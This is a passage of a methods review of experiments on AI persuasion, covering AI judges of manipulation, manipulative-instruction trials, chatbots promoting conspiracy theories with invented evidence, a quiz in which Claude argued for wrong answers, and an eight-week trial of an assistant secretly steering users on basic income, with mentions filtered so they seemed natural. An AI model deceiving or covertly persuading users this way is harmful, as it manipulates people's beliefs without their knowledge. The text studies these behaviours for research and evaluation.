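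The judge's reliability depends on the kind of reply. It was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by two to five outside professors. Its accuracy fell to 57.3% on a harder set drawn from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, each labelled by two people. In that set, about three in ten of the replies the judge flagged did not contain the move, according to the human labels.

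The humans may have been wrong about some of these. When experts labelled a small number of the hard cases, they agreed with the judge more than with the laypeople. The researchers present this as a point in the judge's favour, but the experts' agreement was only 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with the laypeople, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Borderline replies may have no settled right answer.

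Neither set was a random sample of ordinary replies, so neither provides the error rates needed to correct the 30.3% and 8.8%. With a random sample, the correction would be simple:

True rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here f is the share of clean replies that the judge wrongly flags, and s is the share of manipulative replies that it catches. If f were 4% and s were 94%, the 30.3% would fall only to 29.2%, but the 8.8% would fall to 5.3%. Wrong flags matter most when manipulation is rare, as it probably is in everyday use. A low rate from an AI judge is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot manipulates people until someone has checked a sample of the flagged and unflagged replies by hand.

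### Whether the manipulative instructions worked

In the DeepMind experiments, participants in the UK, the US and India gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented health supplements. About a third talked to a model instructed to manipulate them, a third talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and the rest read information cards.

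People who began neutral or on the persuader's side counted as strengthened if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People who began on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the middle:

| Outcome | Manipulative instructions | Goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy, switched | 49% | 46% | 31% |
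| Finance, strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance, switched | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health, strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health, switched | 55% | 41% | 46% |

The manipulative instructions did significantly better than the goal alone in three of these six comparisons, one in finance and both in health. They made no significant difference to any of the six measured actions, such as signing a petition or investing a bonus.

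The AI judge rated only the policy conversations, so the evidence that more frequent manipulation does not reliably increase persuasion comes from only part of the study. In finance and health, where the manipulative instructions did change more minds, nobody counted how often the model used manipulative tactics.

The policy result, though not statistically significant, is also imprecise. Among people who began on the other side, the manipulative instructions raised the share who switched by about 3 or 4 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −3 to +10. That interval includes a ten-point advantage, which would matter a great deal in a referendum.

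This comparison cannot isolate the effect of deception either, because both versions of the model deceived participants by hiding their goal. It estimates the effect of the manipulative instructions. Estimating the effect of the hidden goal would require a version that disclosed it.

### The slanted control cards

The information cards were one-sided as well. Each person in the policy control group read six arguments for the same side, presented as summaries of opinions from top Google Search results. The finance cards gave three reasons to buy one fund and three to avoid the other. The health cards were invented reviews, three praising one supplement and three criticising its rival.

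The cards therefore worked like a deceptive leaflet, and the study measures whether the AI was more persuasive than the cards. In health, the cards strengthened the views of 58% of the people who were neutral or already agreed with them, and the model with manipulative instructions did so for 59%. The study had no neutral control to show how many people would have moved anyway, so the similar percentages don't establish that the model had no effect.

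Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, which is a good reason to test in more than one country. But the researchers pooled participants who read cards with those who talked to the AI, so the comparisons don't show whether AI manipulation works better or worse in India. Participants there may have been more willing to sign a petition whatever they had read.

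### Why less accurate chatbots were more persuasive

The British experiments found an uncomfortable pattern. Most of the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive also made it less accurate:

| Change | Effect on opinion (points) | Effect on the share of accurate claims (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several possible replies from Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
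| Training Llama to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |

Llama is a family of models that anyone can download and retrain. Hackenburg and colleagues trained another model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Other changes had smaller effects. Using ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and giving the chatbot information about the user added about 0.4.

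The more persuasive chatbots made more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones, so the inaccurate claims may not be what persuaded people. When instructed to concentrate on facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. Using 25 and 10 as the totals, inaccurate claims rose from about 2 to between 9 and 10 per conversation, and accurate claims rose from about 8 to between 15 and 16. Either increase could explain why the chatbot became more persuasive.

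The falsehoods may be a by-product of producing so many claims. A chatbot that has to produce 25 facts about rail policy may run out of well-supported ones and start making things up. Consistent with this, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

They also tested this directly by randomly assigning some people to a version of Llama told to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the version told to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers treat this as some evidence that falsehood is a by-product, but the evidence is very weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In conversations with ten claims each, that is one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations. Even if false claims were highly persuasive,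 so few extra ones would hardly affect the average.

Inaccurate claims can do harm even if they are a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' model predicted would be the most persuasive, the chatbots moved opinion by 15.9 points and made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. Across all the persuasive conversations, they averaged 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. A campaign that cared only about persuasion would therefore expose each person to about seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

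### Conspiracy theories with and without a truthfulness rule

To measure how much falsehood contributes to persuasion, researchers should randomly assign people to a chatbot that must stay truthful or to one that may invent evidence. Both chatbots should use the same model and argue for the same side during the same weeks. Researchers then need to fact-check the chatbots' claims to confirm that the rule made a real difference to accuracy. The Llama test did not meet this last requirement.

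The conspiracy experiments come close to this design. Costello and colleagues asked each person to name a theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. They then talked for about five minutes to a version of GPT-4o that argued for or against the theory:

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when promoting the theory | Change in belief after promoting (points) | Change in belief after debunking (points) |
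|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the truthfulness rule, the chatbot promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. The rule cut its ability to promote them by about 60% but barely changed its ability to debunk them.

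The three rows come from separate groups of people, and the researchers did not preregister the experiment with the truthfulness rule. Its participants were 48 years old on average, compared with 59 in the other two experiments. But if they had been harder to persuade, debunking should have been weaker too. Age was also not reliably linked to how far people moved. The rule is therefore the most likely explanation.

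Part of the drop occurred because the chatbot stopped doing what it was told. In 14.8% of the conversations under the rule, it did not try to promote the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. From this we can work out roughly what happened in the rest:

(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) ÷ 0.852 = 7.8 points

When the chatbot did make the case using mostly accurate claims, it therefore raised belief by about 8 points, compared with 12 for the standard version. That four-point difference may understate how much falsehood adds, because the chatbot probably cooperated more often when a theory had some real evidence behind it, and those theories may be easier to promote. The fair comparison includes all participants, even those whose chatbot refused, and measures the effect of the instruction to use accurate claims.

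A later experiment in the same series gave four other models permission to invent evidence:

| Model | False claims when promoting the theory | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory rather than promoting it. Among the three models that mostly cooperated, Claude had the smallest share of false claims and the largest effect. The share of false claims is therefore a poor guide to which chatbot will mislead people most. The models differ in many other ways, so this result does not show that Claude's lower share of false claims increased its effect.

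### Truthful and deceptive persuasion of paid quiz takers

A quiz offers a simpler way to compare persuasion toward true and false claims, because every question has a correct answer. The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* had 888 quiz takers: 354 talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the quiz, 354 talked to a paid human persuader, and 180 worked alone. Each person answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. For each question, a computer randomly selected whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

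| Persuader's instruction | Followed Claude | Followed the human | Claude's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| Push the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |

The rates in the first column include answers people would have chosen without the persuader, so they don't show that truth is twice as persuasive as falsehood. A quiz taker who ignores the persuader and gets 70% of the questions right will appear to follow 70% of the truthful advice and 30% of the deceptive advice. To measure the persuader's effect in each direction, researchers have to subtract what people choose when they work alone, which is why the quiz included a solo group. Compared with that group, Claude raised people's scores when it was truthful and lowered them when it was deceptive.

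The total influence is easier to calculate. People got 88.6% of the questions right when Claude steered them towards the right answer, and 100 − 45.7 = 54.3% when it steered them towards the wrong one. Changing which answer Claude steered people towards therefore shifted scores by 34 points, compared with 20 or 21 for the human persuaders.

Claude's lead over the humans was much bigger when both were trying to mislead. This may be because truthful persuaders had little room to do better, since even the humans got people to the right answer 85% of the time. Some of the humans may also have disliked lying or been bad at it. The researchers point to the greater conviction in Claude's language, but they did not randomize conviction, so they cannot show it was the cause.

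The quiz takers became less willing to follow the AI as the quiz went on. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments suggesting that this decline depends on whether people find out they were misled. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, an AI's advice in the first four conversations was always right, right half the time or always wrong, and participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, they never saw the answers.

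With feedback, an AI that had always been right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant. People could not tell from the conversations alone that an adviser had been wrong every time. Jones and colleagues chose hard questions, on which students in an earlier test scored only 47%, so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. Arguments for the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident in their answers.

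The feedback participants get in a study has to match what people would get in the situation it represents. A shopper finds out within days that a toaster does not work, but a voter may never find out that a claim about a candidate was false. An experiment that shows participants the right answer after every conversation will underestimate how long a chatbot could keep deceiving a voter.

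## Sample size, preregistration and analysis

A study with the right control and outcome measure can still mislead if it has too few participants or if the researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data.

### From two percentages to an effect

In the e-book experiment, 61.2% of the 404 people who used the persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book, against 22.4% of the 402 who used the search page. The effect is the difference, 38.8 percentage points. Its standard error depends on both percentages and on the number of people in each group:

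Standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n₀)

= √(0.612 × 0.388 ÷ 404 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 402) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

95% interval = 38.8 ± 1.96 × 3.2 = 32.5 to 45.1 points

If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Salvi and colleagues used a regression that weights the five AI models equally, but their standard errors for the two groups, 2.4 and 2.1 points, also combine to 3.2 points.

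A difference in points takes no account of how many people the chatbot could have persuaded. About 22% would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, so only the other 78% were open to persuasion. The persuasion rate is the share of those people who moved:

Persuasion rate = (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀) = 38.8 ÷ 77.6 = 50%

The 95% interval for this rate runs from about 43% to 56%. The persuasion rate helps compare studies with different starting points. A chatbot that raises support from 10% to 15% has persuaded about 6% of the people who did not already support the position, while one that raises it from 90% to 95% has persuaded half of them. The formula assumes that the chatbot discouraged nobody. If its pushiness made some people avoid a book they would otherwise have chosen, it must have persuaded more than half of those who would not have chosen it on their own to produce the same total.

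### How many people a study needs

Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is as large as they expect. With n people in each group, the standard error of a difference in SD units is √(2 ÷ n). An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that line, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting the expected effect d equal to 2.8 standard errors gives the sample size:

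n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The open conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 SD, which takes about 120 people per group to detect. The covert chatbot had an effect of 0.034 SD, which takes about 13,600 people per group.

A small study is likely to miss a small effect, and to exaggerate it when it does find it. With 120 people per group, the standard error is 0.13 SD, so an estimate has to reach 0.25 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.034 SD, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it at least sevenfold. When journals and newspapers prefer significant results, a collection of small studies will make AI look more persuasive than it is.

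For a yes/no outcome, the formula is:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 people per group, and detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000. The covert chatbot's estimated effect on the yes/no version of the basic income question was one percentage point, so reducing the scale to yes or no would roughly triple the sample needed.

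### What baseline measures save

Most of the variation in people's final opinions comes from the opinions they started with. If researchers measure those beforehand and adjust for them, they remove much of the noise. When the baseline measures explain a share R² of the variance, the required sample shrinks by the factor 1 − R²:

| True effect | No baseline | R² = 0.5 | R² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
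| 0.36 SD | 121 per group | 60 | 24 |
| 0.20 SD | 392 | 196 | 78 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,568 | 784 | 314 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,564 | 6,782 | 2,713 |

A single earlier answer that correlates at 0.7 with the final one explains about half of its variance (R² of about 0.5). Velez and colleagues got much more precision by using six earlier measures of each person's view of basic income, plus their trust in the platform and how much they used it. Their main comparison had 1,154 people in one group and 1,412 in the other. Without baseline information, groups of that size would have a standard error of about 0.040 SD. The study's standard error was 0.018 SD, which is what we would expect if the baseline measures explained about four-fifths of the variance. The study could still reliably detect only effects of 0.05 SD or more (2.8 × 0.018).

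The adjustment is a regression:

Outcome = a + b × treatment + c × (baseline − average baseline) + e × treatment × (baseline − average baseline)

Treatment is 1 for people assigned to the persuasive chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and b is the treatment effect. The last term lets the effect vary with people's first answers. Researchers can instead subtract each person's first answer from their last, but this adds noise if the two answers correlate at less than 0.5. The regression avoids this problem in a large sample.

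The analysis should adjust only for variables measured before the persuasion began. If a persuasive chatbot makes people trust it more, adjusting for trust measured afterwards compares these people with control participants who reached the same level of trust for other reasons. The groups are then no longer alike, so the estimated effect can be too high or too low.

### What to fix in a preregistration

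Even if a chatbot has no effect, researchers who leave decisions open until they have seen the data are more likely to find one. With each choice fixed in advance, the chance of a false finding is 5%:

| Choice left open | What the researchers do | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Report the best of three unrelated outcomes | 14% |
| Direction of the test | Run a one-sided test in whichever direction the result points | 10% |
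| Subgroups | Report the best of 17 separate subgroups | 58% |
| Stopping | Test after each fifth of the sample and stop at the first significant result | 14% |

Researchers who leave several analysis choices open until they see the data have more chances of getting a false positive. The preregistered plan should name one main outcome and give the exact wording of the questions that measure it and the formula for combining the answers.

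The preregistration should also state whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, and the predicted direction if it is one-sided. A one-sided test checks for an effect in only one direction and needs about a fifth fewer people than a two-sided test. Velez and colleagues registered a one-sided test because they predicted that the covert chatbot would move people towards the side it argued. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect, was 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, and the 95% interval for the effect starts at zero. Because they chose the test beforehand, they could justifiably call the effect statistically significant, but that description depends on the test being one-sided.

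With a one-sided test, researchers have to treat a backfire of any size as no evidence of an effect. That can make it a poor choice for studying chatbots. When researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it lowered belief in them by 14 points.

Exclusions are harder to quantify because there are so many ways to justify removing someone. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), for example, reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still detectable after two weeks, with a p-value of 0.043 after the researchers removed two outliers more than two standard deviations from the mean. If answers follow a bell curve, about one person in twenty falls outside that cutoff through ordinary variation. Only 45 people remained in the comparison, so putting the two back could move the p-value above 0.05. A plan should state the cutoff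 and commit the researchers to reporting the result with and without the exclusions.

It is safest to exclude people only for things that happened before the chat, such as failing an attention check in the opening questions. A long or irritating conversation may make people careless, so excluding those who fail a later check can remove different kinds of people from the two groups.

For a yes/no outcome, researchers have to specify in their plan how they will count neutral answers. If a chatbot moves 60 people in 1,000 from "oppose" to "neutral" and changes nobody else, the effect is zero when researchers count supporters, but six percentage points when they count everyone who isn't opposed. Chen and colleagues specified in their plan that only support would count as a yes. Velez and colleagues hadn't specified their coding, so they listed it as a departure from the plan. With a scale from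 0 to 100, researchers can also report results for several cutoffs. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a randomised trial with adults aged 45 to 75, counted people whose intention to get screened rose above 50, then repeated the analysis with cutoffs of 25 and 75.

Claims that an effect differs between subgroups need a test of that difference. The covert chatbot's effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 SD among those who didn't, but the difference had a p-value of 0.38, so these results are weak evidence that trust makes people easier to persuade. If a sample splits into equal halves, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect takes four times as many people.

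The plan should also state the sample size or date at which data collection ends. Researchers who need to analyze the data before then can use a stricter significance threshold for every analysis. With five evenly spaced analyses, a threshold of about 1.6% for each keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

### Changes to the plan

Some changes to a preregistered plan are unavoidable, and reporting them honestly is a good sign. Velez and colleagues reported six. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to the covert chatbot had encountered basic income, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics. Every group received these additions, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups was still valid. The plan also required one check before anyone exported the data, but the researchers ran it about eleven hours after the final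 survey opened, when they had already seen preliminary results.

The most consequential change was cancelling a second survey, planned for four weeks later, because the first effect was so small. The cancellation could not have inflated the 0.034 SD effect. But if researchers follow up only large effects, the published evidence on how long persuasion lasts will come from unusually successful attempts.

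A preregistration also records predictions that turn out to be wrong. Salvi and colleagues predicted that labels would reduce sponsored choices, that people using a chatbot would keep their books more often than people using search, and that learning about the promotion would not change people's decisions. They found clear evidence against the last prediction and no significant support for the other two. Without the preregistration, they could have presented all three results as expected.

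### Unequal dropout

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but people who dislike being argued with may quit the study. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people in each group support a tax, and the chatbot changes nobody's mind but annoys 100 opponents so much that they quit. Support among the remaining 900 is 66.7%, compared with 60% in the control group, so the chatbot appears to have raised support by 6.7 points.

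One way to see how much damage dropout could have done is to trim the other group to match. If 100 more people left the treatment group, the researchers remove 100 from the control group, first choosing supporters and then opponents:

Removing 100 supporters: 500 ÷ 900 = 55.6%, so the effect is 11.1 points

Removing 100 opponents: 600 ÷ 900 = 66.7%, so the effect is zero

If the chatbot only caused people to leave the study and never caused anyone to stay, the true effect on people who would have stayed in either group lies between the two bounds, apart from chance error. The range here includes zero, so this study wouldn't show that the chatbot persuaded anyone.

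The colorectal screening trial used a simpler check, in which the researchers assumed that people who dropped out had kept their original intention. This check would give the right answer in the tax example, but not if the chatbot had hardened people's opposition before they left.

Equal dropout rates are reassuring, but they don't rule out bias, because one group may lose opponents while the other loses supporters. In the covert persuasion experiment, between 81.2% and 81.3% of each group answered the final survey. The researchers also tested whether 20 characteristics measured earlier predicted dropout differently across groups and found no sign that they did. Studies can limit this problem by having participants answer all the opening questions before the computer assigns them to groups. People who leave before assignment cannot bias the comparison, though their absence may make the sample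 less representative.

### Many comparisons

Five versions of a shopping assistant allow ten pairwise comparisons. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Holm's less conservative method multiplies the smallest p-value by ten, the next smallest by nine and so on, and stops at the first adjusted p-value that is not significant.

Salvi and colleagues used a third method of correcting for multiple comparisons, which accounts for the overlap between comparisons that share a group. They simulated 500,000 sets of results with no true differences and recorded the largest apparent difference in each, relative to its standard error. The corrected p-value is the share of simulations in which that largest difference exceeded the observed one. For the drop in sponsored choices when the researchers added labels and a warning, the p-value was about 0.10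 uncorrected and 0.47 corrected, and would have been 1 with Bonferroni.

The 0.47 is the probability that ten comparisons would produce at least one difference this large by chance. A regulator interested only in labels doesn't need that probability, and a study designed for the regulator could name the label comparison as its single main test. Here the result would not have been statistically significant even as the only main test.

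For exploratory analyses, researchers often control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of their statistically significant findings that are false. A 5% limit is reasonable for choosing ideas to test again, but less suitable for a single result that someone will base a rule on.

### "Not significant" and "no effect"

A non-significant result shows that an effect of zero is compatible with the data, but many other values may be too. To conclude that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, then use an equivalence test to show that the true effect is probably smaller. They do this by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between that smallest effect and its negative.

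If a regulator would care about a label that changed sponsored choices by five points, the e-book experiment can't rule out an effect large enough to matter, because its 90% interval runs from a drop of about 11 points to no change. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion in a different experiment, in which 95.7% of the chatbot's claims counted as accurate. The two results needn't conflict, because a statement of intent is a different kind of disclosure from a label on a book.

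The covert chatbot is the reverse case. Its effect is statistically significant, but the 90% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.064 SD, so someone who considers anything below 0.1 SD negligible can conclude that the effect is negligible. Someone worried about a close election might choose a much lower threshold. If the true effect is zero, a study without baseline measures needs about 1,700 people per group to show that the effect is smaller than 0.1 SD.

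### Effects that vary by issue and model

When a study covers several issues, researchers have to decide how to average them. A fixed-effect analysis assumes one true effect and treats all variation as chance. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ between issues. In both, each result gets a weight:

Weight = 1 ÷ (standard error² + τ²)

Here τ is the SD of the true effects across issues, which a fixed-effect analysis sets to zero.

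Chen and colleagues preregistered a fixed-effect analysis for their November 2025 experiment but switched to random effects, and report that their conclusions held either way. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on immigration, the average effect was 19.3 percentage points with a standard error of 12.1, so the 95% interval includes zero. On the minimum wage, it was 16.7 points with a standard error of 1.4. The immigration estimate is less certain because it averages two very different results. The published numbers imply a gain of about 31 points when Claude argued for lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants and about 7 when it argued against them. With only two results, the wide interval reflects uncertainty about what would happen in other cases, not about whether Claude persuaded the people in the experiment.

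The same uncertainty can hide differences between models. Across both issues, the 95% intervals for Claude and Grok 4 overlap substantially. On the minimum wage alone, Claude's effect was 6.0 points larger than Grok's, with a standard error of at most about 2, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Researchers ranking models should compare them on the same issue before averaging.

Recruiting more people cannot make up for having too few issues. If true effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of five points, the standard error of the average can't fall below 5 ÷ √k, where k is the number of issues. This minimum is 3.5 points with two issues, 1.6 with ten, and 0.2 with the 707 issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used in their British experiments.

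### Pooling trials

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pooled average combines cases in which AI was more persuasive than humans with cases in which it was less persuasive, so it doesn't establish that the two are equally persuasive. About 76% of the variation between the results came from real differences rather than chance. The outcomes included policy support, vaccination intentions, ratings of how effective a message seemed, and answers in a quiz. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, the source of the quiz result, found that Claude's lead over the human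 persuaders was much bigger when both were deceiving, a difference that the pooled average doesn't show. The search also ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3, so the average is weak evidence about the models that have since beaten champion debaters.

Hölbling and colleagues found that the model, the type of conversation and the subject together explained 82% of the variation between studies. With only 12 results, a formula with that many categories can fit well by chance. Their two checks for missing studies also gave conflicting results, and 12 results are too few to decide between them. In one check, smaller studies tended to report different effects from larger ones, which may mean some results were never published. The other showed no sign of missing studies.

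Newer syntheses cover more studies but address different questions. The Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* describes a meta-analysis of 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, in which more recent studies found that people rated AI-generated false text as more accurate and credible. These ratings don't measure persuasion. Effects from the same publication also often share participants or materials, so the 60 effects contain less information than 60 separate studies would.

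In November 2026, Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, a review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. It is meant to be updated as new trials appear. Velez and colleagues contrast their 0.034 SD for covert persuasion with the review's average from nine trials, in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 SD. But those nine trials differ from theirs in more than secrecy. They measured belief in conspiracy theories rather than support for a policy, and participants had conversations about the subject rather than seeing passing mentions of it.

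Software can now do much of the work of collecting study results. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out meta-analyses automatically. The paper's table of persuasion studies includes one that measured the perceived strength of pro-vaccine arguments, one that measured support for a ban on assault weapons and one that tested labels disclosing a message's source. Converting such results to SD units makes it possible to average them, but the average would not estimate any particular effect.

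Pooling works best when researchers plan for it. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two studies of warnings about persuasive AI. They fitted the same regression in both, separately for each combination of the other things they had randomised, so every estimate entering the average came from a randomised comparison. Because the studies used different outcomes, they converted each result to a percentage:

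Reduction = 1 − (effect with the warning ÷ effect without it)

If a chatbot moves people by 10 points without a warning and 7 points with one, the warning reduces the effect by 30%. This percentage becomes very imprecise when the chatbot hardly persuades anyone. With a standard error of one point on each effect, the 95% interval for the 30% reduction runs from about 6% to 54%. If the effects were 3 and 2.1 points with the same standard errors, the reduction would still be 30%, but the interval would run from about −50% to 110%.

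Researchers can make a study easier to pool with others by publishing the number of people, the average and the standard deviation for every group, including groups with disappointing results. Hölbling and colleagues had to drop four papers because the statistics were missing and their authors, when asked, did not supply enough to calculate an effect.

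## Testing covert persuasion in ordinary use

In nearly all trials of AI persuasion, researchers pay people to discuss a subject the researchers chose. These trials may overstate AI's influence, because an operator outside a study has to get people's attention first. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is difficult.

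Studies that pay people to talk to a chatbot may also understate AI's influence. Participants usually talk to the chatbot only once, and it starts arguing within minutes. The assistant someone uses at home may have given them good advice for a year, may remember what they said about their job, and can return to the same argument every week.

To find out which problem matters more, researchers have to give people an assistant they will use for their own purposes, then randomly choose whose assistant has a hidden aim. Velez and colleagues did this in their eight-week study of basic income.

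### An assistant for 3,160 voters

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The assistant could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers asked people who already used another AI to have it summarize their preferences, then give the summary to the new assistant so that it would know something about them from the start.

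For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant for tasks such as planning trips, checking political claims and looking up economic data. They then sorted 3,160 active users into blocks of 20 people with similar opinions and habits, and divided each block at random among three groups:

| Group | People | Assistant for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
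| Covert | 1,422 | Secretly argued against the person's view of basic income | Autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Autumn |
| Open conversation | 632 | Unmodified | Basic income, arguing against the person's view |

During the eight weeks, everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

The researchers chose basic income as the topic to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have a plausible motive to promote it, as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

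The hidden instruction told the model to add one or two sentences on basic income only when a conversation already touched on a related subject, and at most once per conversation. Another AI model judged whether each mention sounded natural. If a mention in a reply's closing paragraph seemed forced, the software deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. In May 2025, by contrast, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions.

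### How often the assistant found an opening

Before the experiment began, the researchers tried the instruction on 100 opening messages from the first four weeks. The assistant raised basic income in 30% of those conversations when arguing for the policy and 23% when arguing against it. In the experiment, it did so in about 3.4% of conversations. One likely reason for the drop is that the researchers paid people to look up economic data and check political claims during the first four weeks, whereas afterwards people talked about whatever they liked.

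The share of the covert group that had encountered the subject rose from a third after five weeks to 60% by the end, helped by the news story and conversation topics that the researchers added partway through to get people talking about economics. They estimate that reaching 60% at the earlier pace would have taken another 11 weeks. A company that only changed its system prompt might therefore reach fewer people in the same time.

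The covert assistant moved opinion by 0.034 SD (1 percentage point on the yes/no question), and the open conversation moved it by 0.36 SD (21 percentage points).

### Intention-to-treat and complier effects

The 0.034 SD is an intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone assigned to the covert assistant with everyone assigned to the ordinary one, whether or not basic income came up in their conversations. This is the right figure for judging how a company would affect its users' opinions by installing such an instruction.

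It does not measure how much the argument changed the views of the people who heard it. Comparing people in the covert group who heard the argument with those who didn't would be misleading, because the assistant raised it when people talked about jobs or money, and people worried about their jobs may already view basic income differently.

The complier effect avoids this problem by using only the random assignment. Assignment to the covert assistant raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction had no effect on anyone else, the whole average effect must come from those 51 people in every 100:

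Complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ increase in exposure = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 = 0.067 SD

Velez and colleagues report an estimate of 0.068 SD (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136), calculated from unrounded figures. The 51-point figure is lower than the 60% because some mentions of basic income did not support the assigned side and the two figures are based on slightly different groups of people.

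The calculation assumes that the instruction changed opinions only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If the more hedged mentions also changed opinions, 0.067 SD is too high. The calculation also assumes that the instruction never prevented such a conversation for someone who would have had one with the ordinary assistant. This second assumption is safe here because fewer than 1% of people with the ordinary assistant had such a conversation.

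The open conversation's effect was about 10.6 times as large as the covert assistant's. The covert assistant's argument reached 51% of the group, which accounts for a factor of about two (1 ÷ 0.51). The remaining factor of more than five comes from the argument's weaker effect on the people who received it. If limited reach were the only reason for the difference, those people would have moved by about 0.36 SD, and the average across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD. The actual average was less than a fifth of that.

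### Why the mentions had so little effect

Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention in a conversation about something else is a much weaker treatment than a sustained argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open one.

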